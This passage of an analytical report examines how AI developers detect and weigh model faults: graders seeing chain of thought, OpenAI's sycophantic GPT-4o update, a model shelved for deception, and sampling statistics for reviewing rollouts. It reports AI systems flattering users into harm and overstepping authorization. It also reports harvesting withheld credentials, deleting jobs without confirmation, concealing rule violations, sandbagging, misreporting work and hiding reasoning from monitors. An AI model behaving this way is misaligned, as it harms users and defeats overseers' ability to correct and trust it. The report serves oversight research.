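People could have found the larger error by reading what the graders received. A random sample of 100 grader inputs has a 99.98% chance of including at least one from the affected 8%, but the reader would have to know that the chain of thought should not be there to recognize the error. Staff could also test for the problem automatically by changing the reasoning in a sample of rollouts, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the scores change.

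OpenAI made a similar mistake and found it with software. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account. OpenAI had built a system to detect training on chains of thought and used it to scan earlier runs. It found that graders had seen the reasoning during part of the training of recent models, including in 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A random sample of 100 of those trajectories would have had a 78% chance of including an affected one, so a small manual audit would have been less reliable here than at Anthropic.

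OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little harm, for two reasons. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and found no difference in this measure. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

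Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He still worries about rare statements. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowered the score only in those, it would penalize 1.5 rollouts in every 100,000 (the review gives a figure ten times too high). The average scores and the measure of monitoring would hardly change, but the model might learn never to mention the goal.

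OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer suggests that the staff, or models searching for anomalies, may have read enough rollouts to know. Someone who read 3,000 randomly chosen affected rollouts from early in training, before the model had learned to leave such statements out, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

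The reviewer's conclusions also depend on trusting OpenAI, and he says the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively. He adds that other causes may matter more than these accidents. Models often learn from the outputs of earlier models, whose reasoning may already be misleading, and training a model to give acceptable answers can make its reasoning look more acceptable too. So a developer could prevent every accidental exposure and still have a model whose reasoning leaves out what a reader most needs to see.

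After Anthropic's error, Redwood staff argued that such mistakes will become more dangerous, and more likely, as developers hand more of their work to AI. Anthropic does not think the errors it found in its own processes during Mythos Preview's development created significant risk, but it says the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for much more capable models.

### When the written account is too mild

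Staff can also notice and measure a problem but describe it too mildly. Claude Mythos 5 found an example when it compared the draft system card for Claude Opus 5 with internal records of retracted claims. An outside reviewer would have struggled to catch this without the internal measurements, because a mild description reads the same whether the fault is mild or the writer has softened it.

The check was not independent, since Anthropic chose both the model and the records. It also worked only because someone had recorded the problem. If pilot users had not reported the retractions and nobody had measured how often they occurred, Mythos 5 would have had little to compare with the draft.

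## How vibe checks are weighed against test scores before release

After staff record a problem, someone has to decide whether it is bad enough to delay a release. This decision is hardest when a model has passed its tests but the people who have talked to it are uneasy. OpenAI faced it in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's post-mortem is the fullest public account of how a company weighed a vibe check against test scores.

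### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, mainly to change its personality and make it more helpful. To make each update, staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

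Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Here this included validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions.

The new model went through four kinds of review. Offline evaluations scored its answers to fixed sets of questions, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experts did vibe checks. Safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help, but also how the model answered questions on subjects such as suicide. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, and OpenAI compared their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they used it.

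At OpenAI, only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and a model that flattered a well-meaning user into a bad decision could pass them. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made them part of its launch process.

The offline scores were generally good, including those for behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

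The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI had intended. Late that night, staff changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists some of what users had reported by then. One user told ChatGPT about giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

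OpenAI now says that launching was the wrong decision and it should have paid closer attention to its testers. Simon Willison, a programmer who commented on the post-mortem the day it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the vibe checks.

The A/B result deserved less weight than it seemed to, even without the testers' doubts. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. A model trained to get good ratings was likely to do well on that measure. The test could show that people liked the answers, but not whether the answers were good for them. The vibe check was the only signal that did not depend on users' approval or on questions written in advance.

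### What the testers had said

OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. By this account, the people making the decision were weighing a vague complaint against several favorable measurements.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI called the update HH internally. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

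Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding in the launch review. But "too eager to validate the user" is a fair description of sycophancy, so OpenAI's wording may make the warning sound vaguer than it was. The Times had good access, interviewing more than 40 current and former employees according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Still, people who recall a warning after a public failure may remember it as clearer than it was.

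The accounts also differ on motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the Times report, states that management approved the release to prioritize engagement. OpenAI says it relied on positive signals from users. Both may be describing the same data, because a user who comes back every day raises engagement and also appears satisfied.

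The version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. A/B tests and vibe checks can miss such problems because both usually compare a new model with the current one. Testers who have used a flattering model for months may notice that its successor flatters more, but they are less likely to object to the level they are used to.

### OpenAI's promise, and whether it kept it

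After the rollback, OpenAI promised to approve model behavior explicitly for every launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process.

OpenAI appears to have kept its commitment on testing. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, it reported that the main version scored about a third as high as GPT-4o on a sycophancy evaluation, where lower is better. Outsiders have much less evidence about its other commitments. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked who had authorized the April update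 and what threshold the update had to meet.

The best evidence of a change is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model, partly because it behaved deceptively. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had mostly only tracked deceptive behavior.

That only partly fulfills OpenAI's promise to act on testers' impressions even when the numbers are good, because some of the numbers for GPT-6.1 Astra were bad. The public record contains no clear case in which OpenAI stopped a launch on a vibe check alone. There could be unreported cases, since a company has little reason to announce that it held back a small update.

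### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Test results played a part. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the report did not name. The model behaved more deceptively in the tests, and in some it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and tried to use external tools when that was unsafe.

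GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. This progress may be related to the safety concerns. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but sometimes the obstacle is that the user never gave it permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the decision as a choice between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authorization.

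That choice depends on how much unauthorized action a company will accept in return for more finished work, so no test can settle it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain acknowledging that with anything to do with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off." OpenAI therefore used judgment at least when it set the threshold. It is less clear whether the model failed a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, or whether leaders looked at the mixed results and decided that the losses outweighed the gains. OpenAI has not published the threshold or said whether any tester objected to the model after using it.

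The timing may also have influenced the decision, since the July attack on Hugging Face and the September training breach, which Mint notes involved a different model, were both recent. After these incidents, OpenAI could reasonably demand more from a model that exceeded its authorization than it might have a year earlier, even if the scores were identical.

A comparison with the previous model is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because the result depends on the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a new suite of evaluations of whether models respect boundaries and stay within their authorized scope. But the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint. Both results can be correct, since the tests put the models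 in different situations.

The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues more broadly that a model's scores on simulations of everyday use cannot establish that it is better aligned, and that a company that means "better on the evals" should say so. This goes slightly too far, because overstepping less often across a wide range of realistic tasks is some evidence of a model's general tendencies. But the narrower wording would have made it clearer what OpenAI had established about GPT-6 Astra and what it had inferred.

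OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was the company's first public model to reach the "high" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model, the decision delayed the launch by about two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October the shelved model would have launched.

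### Anthropic's 24-hour test

Developers also have to decide when their staff can start using a model. Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic allowed internal use as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the capability and safety tests it ran during training. Mythos Preview was improving so quickly that the company added a 24-hour restriction. During that time, it gave the first usable version only to a small group of testers and kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, where a model can act on Anthropic's systems.

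Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel, some of which produced scores. An automated auditor ran test conversations on a larger scale than usual, including a version in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test. Staff also tested for sandbagging and measured how well the model could evade safeguards. They replayed a week of employees' real coding prompts through the model and reviewed its recent behavior in reinforcement learning.

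Security specialists did something closer to a vibe check by improvising attempts to get the model to steal its own weights or the cryptographic keys that protect Anthropic's systems. The model refused even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of following it.

The team combined the findings into one recommendation to go ahead, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block. The checks had found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but they had found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. They had also found that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitted a wrong mathematical proof.

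The most serious behavior appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for login credentials and obtained some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version published an employee's technical material on a public web page against the employee's wishes. Another was asked to stop one evaluation but shut down all users' similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a few cases, a version hid what it had done. One came across the exact answer to an estimation question while using a prohibited method, then reasoned that its own answer should not be too accurate.

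Anthropic later identified several reasons the test missed this. The auditor struggled to fake the very long sessions in which the worst behavior arose. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work a whole company would give the model, but letting more people in would have defeated the purpose of the gate. The deadline also encouraged everyone to look for blatant failures.

Most checks of this size would have missed cover-ups and attempts to get around restrictions simply because they were so rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At a rate of exactly one in a million, the team would have needed about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Attempts to get around restrictions were more common, at just under 0.01% of completions, but the team would still have needed about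 30,000 completions for the same chance of seeing one.

The scores were misleading in another way. On every assessment that isolated the model's tendencies, all the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared to pose a lower risk than Claude Opus 4.6. The added danger came from the model's capabilities and from how much freedom staff gave it once they trusted it. Both made each lapse more damaging, which a test of how often a model misbehaves does not measure.

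The improvised attacks missed the problem too, so impressions did no better. Several weeks of real work with automated monitoring revealed it. Anthropic still considers the gate worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on an earlier snapshot and more tests inside the tools that staff use. The gate was a reasonable quick check for gross misalignment, but it could not establish that a model was safe to use widely, and the decision to lift the block depended on accepting that limit.

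### The case against relying on impressions

OpenAI's question in April 2025 was reasonable. A vibe check represents the views of a few people who talk to one another, so one person's unease may spread through the team. Testers also compare a new model with the one they know. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, and the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own test, so some of those users probably missed the sycophancy that had caused the trouble in April.

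Research on preferences gives more reason for caution, because people often don't separate style from substance when they judge answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that were more or less assertive. Annotators missed some of the factual errors in the assertive answers. A confident model can therefore seem more accurate than it is, which is a particular danger when vibe-checking a model like Opus 5, whose main fault was overconfidence.

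Flattery can have the same effect. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. Preference models often scored a convincingly written answer that agreed with the misconception higher than an accurate one that contradicted the user. This is only indirect evidence about people, but it helps explain how training on users' ratings could make ChatGPT more agreeable.

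The largest body of data comes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, β, and estimates the probability that model A beats model B as 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)). In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms to the exponent for the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The strengths calculated with these terms estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

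Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment can remove some real quality along with the style, because a longer answer may win by including something useful. But it shows that the unadjusted ranking partly rewarded how an answer looked.

In April 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI's rollback, Meta announced its Llama 4 models with an Arena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. The rating was for an experimental version optimized for conversation, not the version Meta released for download. LMArena, which said Meta should have made this clearer, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at about 32nd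 place.

Meta could also choose among many candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that the company tested on the Arena before the release. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest scorer would be expected to land about two standard errors above its true strength by luck, so reporting only that score exaggerates how good the variant is.

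Arena votes are impressions, although the site combines them into a score. Having more voters reduces random error but doesn't correct a preference that most of them share, and a developer can train a model to exploit that preference. Expert testers should be harder to sway with emojis, and nobody trains the model directly on their votes. But developers rarely publish anything that would let outsiders check how much better the experts' judgments are.

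### The case against relying on scores

The main argument for listening to testers is that they can object to something nobody has measured. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's personality but didn't measure sycophancy, so the good behavioral scores didn't show whether the model was sycophantic. Adding a sycophancy test afterwards covers that fault, but the next fault may also be one that no test measures.

A model can also get a near-maximum score on one kind of task while a related problem shows up on another. Anthropic uses a suite of more than 100 coding tasks to rate models from 0 to 10 on six qualities, including honesty and respect for instructions. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored close to the top on honesty. In the 24-hour test, however, an early version of Mythos Preview was found submitting proofs it knew to be wrong. These results don't contradict each other, because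 they come from different versions and different kinds of task, but someone who looked only at the coding score would have had no reason to check the mathematics.

As models improve, more tests become too easy to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic says Mythos Preview reached the ceiling on many of the company's most objective tests of dangerous abilities. The company therefore relied more on trends, which are noisy and describe the past, and on reports from internal users, which it calls inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable. For example, it concluded that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

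Leaders are often choosing between testers' opinions of the model and researchers' opinions about which tests matter and what mixed results mean. The researchers' opinions are easier to mistake for measurement because they come with numbers.

An objection from a tester is also more informative than praise. People like a model more when its answers are assertive, flattering or familiar, so testers might approve of a bad model. Those biases don't explain why OpenAI's testers disliked GPT-4o, an agreeable model that users enjoyed. The response to GPT-5 is a warning that testers sometimes object only because a model is unfamiliar, but developers should give more weight to a complaint that goes against the usual biases, as the one about GPT-4o did.

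### Making vibe checks more systematic

Several projects try to keep the breadth of a vibe check while making its results easier to compare. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) automates part of the work. A language model reads pairs of answers from two systems and proposes traits on which they differ, such as friendliness or formality. A panel of other models then scores each pair on those traits. The method keeps a trait if the panel's scores agree, the trait distinguishes the two systems, and it helps predict which answer users prefer.

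In one comparison, the researchers used Arena conversations to set Meta's Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The traits the method found, such as Llama being friendlier and funnier, identified which system had written an answer 80% of the time. They predicted users' preferences only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The method is therefore good at describing how a model's manner has changed but much worse at predicting whether people will like the change, and it would not establish whether the change is good for them. For an update like GPT-4o's, though, a finding that the new version agreed with users far more often would have identified what made the testers uneasy and measured it.

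In the vibe-testing study by Itzhak and colleagues described earlier, changing the prompts to suit a beginner reversed which model was preferred. This suggests recording what kind of user each evaluator is supposed to be, which is easy to do in a release review. If five testers object, leaders should know whether they all tried the same kind of conversation.

Anthropic has taken a simpler step by publishing some of its impressions. The system card for Mythos Preview was the company's first to include a section called "Impressions", because Anthropic thinks formal evaluations often fail to capture a model's character. Staff contributed outputs that they found striking, revealing or amusing. These examples can alert readers to a trait, but they are little evidence of how common it is, because staff chose them for being unusual. Other parts of the section are easier to repeat. In one, staff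 repeatedly sent the model the message "hi", and anyone could do the same with the next model and compare the responses.

A developer could go further with little extra work by having testers use the old and new models without knowing which was which, so that a reputation or version number did not influence them. Testers could write down their objections before anyone saw the A/B results and before discussing them with colleagues. They could also choose some of their own prompts, so that they might still find something unexpected. Over several launches, the developer could then learn whose objections tended to be right, although the judgments themselves would still not be objective.

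### A worked release decision

An objection deserves less weight the more often testers object to models that turn out to be fine. No developer has published real figures, so suppose that 5% of the candidates that pass every test still have a serious fault, and that testers object to 60% of the faulty candidates and 15% of the sound ones.

Out of 1,000 such candidates, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. Testers object to 30 of the faulty ones and, on average, to 142.5 of the sound ones. An objection therefore raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 30 / 172.5, or 17.4%. A leader who launched despite the objection would still release a sound model more than four times out of five.

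Holding the model may still be the better decision, because a bad launch and an unnecessary delay have different costs. If holding always reveals any fault and the developer then fixes it, holding costs one delay every time and avoids a bad launch 17.4% of the time. Holding is worthwhile if a bad launch costs more than 1 / 0.174, or 5.75, times as much as the delay. If the delay costs $2 million, a bad launch would have to cost more than $11.5 million, counting harm to users as well as to the company.

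Now suppose the testers object to 50% of the sound candidates and still catch 60% of the faulty ones. An objection then raises the chance of a fault from 5% before testing to only 5.9%. A bad launch would have to do about 17 times as much harm as the delay to justify holding the release. This is the best argument for OpenAI's original decision. If its testers had thought that most updates felt slightly off, leaders would have learned very little from the complaint about this one.

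| | Testers object to 15% of sound models | Testers object to 50% of sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault after an objection | 17.4% | 5.9% |
| Chance of a fault if nobody objects | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Cost of a bad launch at which holding pays, in delays | More than 5.75 | More than about 17 |

A second objection helps only if it is independent. With the more selective testers, another tester who reached the same view separately would raise the chance of a fault to about 46%, and holding the release would then be worthwhile if a bad launch were more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a delay. If the second tester were only repeating the first one's complaint after reading it on Slack, the chance would stay close to 17.4%.

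It is optimistic to assume that a delay will reveal the fault. If it did so only half the time, a bad launch would have to be 11.5 times as harmful as a delay to justify waiting in the first case, and about 34 times as harmful in the second. In April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so staff who held the update because it felt off would first have had to work out what was wrong and then build a way to measure it. A delay is more likely to be useful when testers can describe the problem precisely, so the Model Behavior team's complaint about excessive validation is a better reason to wait than general unease.

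Developers could not easily learn their testers' error rates from launches alone. If OpenAI released five major updates a year and 5% were seriously faulty, it would expect one such update every four years, far too few to estimate what share its testers catch. It could learn faster by giving testers a mix of unlabeled old checkpoints, some with known faults and some sound. The version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025 would be an obvious choice if the testers had not used it before.

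## Whether human reading stays useful as the number of rollouts grows

A frontier run can produce millions of rollouts, while the three readers in the timetable constructed earlier get through 2,700 in six weeks. But how much they can learn from a random sample depends on how common a behavior is, and hardly at all on how large the run is.

### The limit of random reading

Suppose a behavior occurs in a share p of all rollouts, and readers pick n rollouts at random. The chance that none of the n contains the behavior is (1 − p)ⁿ. For readers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this must equal 5%, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p.

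The table applies this to three rates from Anthropic's screening of Claude Mythos Preview, assuming the readers read 450 rollouts a week, as in the timetable.

| Behavior | Share of rollouts | Rollouts to read for a 95% chance | Weeks of reading | Chance of seeing it in 2,700 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving itself more access than the task allowed | 0.2% | 1,500 | About 3 | Over 99% |
| Attempting to get around network restrictions | 0.05% | 6,000 | About 13 | 74% |
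| Succeeding in getting around them | 0.01% | 30,000 | About 67 | 24% |

So in six weeks of random reading, the team would almost certainly see the most common of these behaviors and probably miss the rarest. To have a good chance of seeing a successful workaround, they would need to read for 2,500 hours, which is well over a year's work.

Readers need about 1,500 rollouts to find a behavior with a frequency of 0.2%, whether the run produced one million rollouts or one billion. But a larger run gives a rare behavior more chances to earn a reward or do damage. A behavior with a frequency of 0.01% occurs 150 times in 1.5 million rollouts and 15,000 times in 150 million. The developer then has reason to worry about rates that it could once ignore, and finding these rarer behaviors requires reading more rollouts.

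If readers go through 2,700 random rollouts without seeing a behavior, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 3/2,700, or 0.11%, of rollouts. In a run of 1.5 million rollouts, it could still occur almost 1,700 times.

Reading some rollouts from every environment is hardly better than reading a random sample. Suppose a run draws equally on 1,000 environments, and the model tries to exploit a loophole in one of them in 10% of its rollouts there, or 0.01% of all rollouts. A reader who knows which environment to look at needs only 29 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior. A reader who doesn't know has to read 29 from each environment, or 29,000 in all, which is about as many as a random sample would require. Readers save effort when they have some clue about where to look, such as a jump in the reward, a newly added environment or a flag from a screen.

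### What a screen changes

Suppose a behavior occurs in 150 of 1.5 million rollouts, or 0.01%, and an automated screen catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other rollouts. These figures are illustrative. The screen would flag 135 real cases and about 1,500 false alarms, so about 8% of the flagged rollouts would be real. Someone who read 35 flagged rollouts at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one real case. At five minutes per rollout, that would take about three hours. Without the screen, it would take about 2,500 hours of reading to have the same chance.

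More generally, if r is the screen's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the number of flagged rollouts to read is about 3f/(rp), as long as false alarms greatly outnumber real cases. The screen reduces the reading by a factor of roughly r/f, or 900 here. Halving the recall to 45% would about double the reading, to 68 rollouts, while a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise it to about 335. For a rare behavior, a developer may therefore gain more from reducing false alarms than from raising recall that is already high.

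Three hours is enough to discover that the behavior exists. Staff who need to examine every flag, perhaps because any one could be a security breach, would spend 136 hours on all 1,635. A run ten times larger would produce ten times as many flags, but discovering the behavior would still require reading only about 35.

All of this depends on whether the screen can detect the behavior. If it can't distinguish a new kind of misconduct from ordinary behavior, it will flag those rollouts no more often than any others. The flagged rollouts would then include an expected 0.15 of the 150 cases, so someone who read every one would probably find none and have to go back to reading 30,000 rollouts at random.

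People also can't check the screen's recall just by reading the rollouts it didn't flag. In the example, it misses 15 cases among almost 1.5 million unflagged rollouts, and someone would have to read about 300,000 of those rollouts for a 95% chance of finding one of the cases. Staff have to test the screen on known cases instead, as Anthropic did with the monitoring for Mythos Preview. Small tests are imprecise. If a screen detects 27 of 30 known cases, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%.

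### How much people read at Anthropic

Three of Anthropic's system cards from 2026 give a rough idea of how much its experts read.

| Model | Transcripts that experts read | Expert time for the whole assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Hundreds or thousands | Many hundreds of hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Hundreds or thousands | Over a hundred hours |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Hundreds | Many person-days |

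The time in the last column covers the entire alignment assessment, including work on tests and analysis, so it is only an upper limit on the time spent reading. If the experts had spent 400 hours on Mythos Preview and read 1,000 transcripts, they would have averaged less than 24 minutes on each. The units also differ. Fifty person-days of eight hours come to 400 hours, so "many person-days" could mean less work than "many hundreds of hours" or about the same amount.

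The table is therefore weak evidence that people at Anthropic are reading less. The models also needed different amounts of scrutiny, because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a striking leap in ability but judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than a model it had already released.

Software reviews far more transcripts than people do. Anthropic says it automatically screened a significant fraction of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning transcripts and 15% of Opus 5's. Even if experts had read 900 transcripts for Opus 5, all of them training rollouts, that would be fewer than one for every 1,600 that Anthropic's tools summarized.

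### The case that reading is losing value

Rollouts are getting longer, so each one takes more time to read. If a rollout took three hours to read properly instead of five minutes, the three readers would finish 12 or 13 a week. Capable models are also harder to follow step by step. Anthropic says these models often choose methods that are less intuitive to the average user when they use complex tools, and that people have an incentive to watch them less closely because they can usually work alone.

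However, length alone is less of a problem than it seems. If a model does something odd about once in every 1,000 pages, a reader has to cover about 3,000 pages for a 95% chance of seeing it, whether those pages come from 3,000 short rollouts or 30 long ones. Reading becomes less effective when the evidence is spread out, because the reader has to connect a remark on page 2 with an action on page 90. For example, a reader who looked at only one part of a transcript could miss that the long-running OpenAI model split a credential into two pieces and reassembled them later.

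The reasoning may also become too dense to understand. Mythos 5 drifted into a compressed notation during training, and OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which means a monitor is less able to tell what the model is doing from its reasoning. A person reading the same reasoning presumably loses much of the same evidence.

The most serious objection to human reading is that some relevant reasoning never appears in the text. Decoded activations sometimes pointed to a grader that the model had not mentioned, and these signs were one of the main themes in the flagged Opus 5 transcripts. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests.

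Outside commentators have made the same objection. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong commentary, argues that monitoring the chain of thought misses any reasoning that doesn't appear there, and that Anthropic underestimates how often its models recognize tests. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about Opus 4.6, for which a model graded 1,000 evaluation transcripts to check for deliberate underperformance. He doubts that a model that intended to underperform would keep saying so.

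If a model recognizes a test without saying so, a human reader has no way to correct for it. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic reproduces, found that Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of transcripts from one set of scenarios. When the institute asked it directly to tell real use from close imitations, the model was right 95% of the time. It can evidently recognize many more tests than it mentions unprompted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its risk assessment, the possibility that awareness of evaluations is more common than the company believes.

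### Whether the text is becoming harder to read

The evidence does not show a steady decline in legibility. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's reasoning as generally legible and a good guide to its actions. Mythos 5's reasoning was less legible, but in the training of Opus 5, which was released later, the closest cases to illegible reasoning were single stray words in a foreign script within otherwise coherent text.

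Anthropic also had a model judge the reasoning in about 3,200 automated test sessions for Opus 5. The judge found more "illegible thinking" (text that is hard to follow and unlike human writing) than in Opus 4.8, but significantly less "unfaithful thinking" (reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's answers). This fits Schoen's view that messy reasoning can be a better sign than polished reasoning.

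The judge was Mythos 5, the model whose own reasoning had become dense. It may rate text as clear that a person would find unclear, so its scores can't replace asking people what they can follow. A developer could test whether people can follow the reasoning by giving readers a set of rollouts with the final actions removed and asking them to predict what the model did. If their predictions became less accurate from one model to the next, the reasoning would be becoming less useful to human readers.

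In a related test, the UK AI Security Institute gave models transcripts in which they had already begun to undermine AI safety research, then let them continue. The model's reasoning and its output disagreed in 15.6% of samples for Mythos 5, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 1.6% for Opus 5. Part of the difference may be that Mythos 5 had more sabotage to conceal, since it actively continued the sabotage in 13.6% of samples, compared with 0.1% for Opus 5. The results still suggest that the gap between what a model writes and what it does can shrink as well as grow.

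### What a reader can see without the motive

A transcript usually shows a model's actions even when the model doesn't write out all of its reasoning. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, a near-final checkpoint of Opus 5 could not open a website with its approved tools. Its instructions were not to fetch pages with command-line programs such as curl, and to tell the user if a page was inaccessible. The model first called the rule unambiguous. It then reasoned that the rule would be absurd if it made some pages impossible to read, used curl and did not tell the user.

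Anthropic decoded the model's activations in this case too. The activations appeared to include ideas such as "deceptive" and "dishonest", and speculation about how a grader would see the action, although this was not a training task. This changes how one understands the motive, but a person with only the transcript could see the rule, the argument against it, the violation and its omission from the answer, and would have enough reason to report the behavior.

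Such examples give only limited support for reading, because Anthropic decoded Opus 5's activations mainly in transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged. They can't show how often both the motive and the misconduct are hidden.

### Judging how serious a case is

Defenders of human reading can accept much of this. They argue that people should no longer expect to find most problems by sampling, and should instead form hypotheses, check the screens and judge how serious each finding is.

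A test in which Opus 5 managed computing jobs shows the need for judgment. The model received a system reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn and that earlier approvals did not carry over. It quoted the reminder, then decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was sufficient authorization, and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic reports this as a case of the model reasoning its way past an approval requirement.

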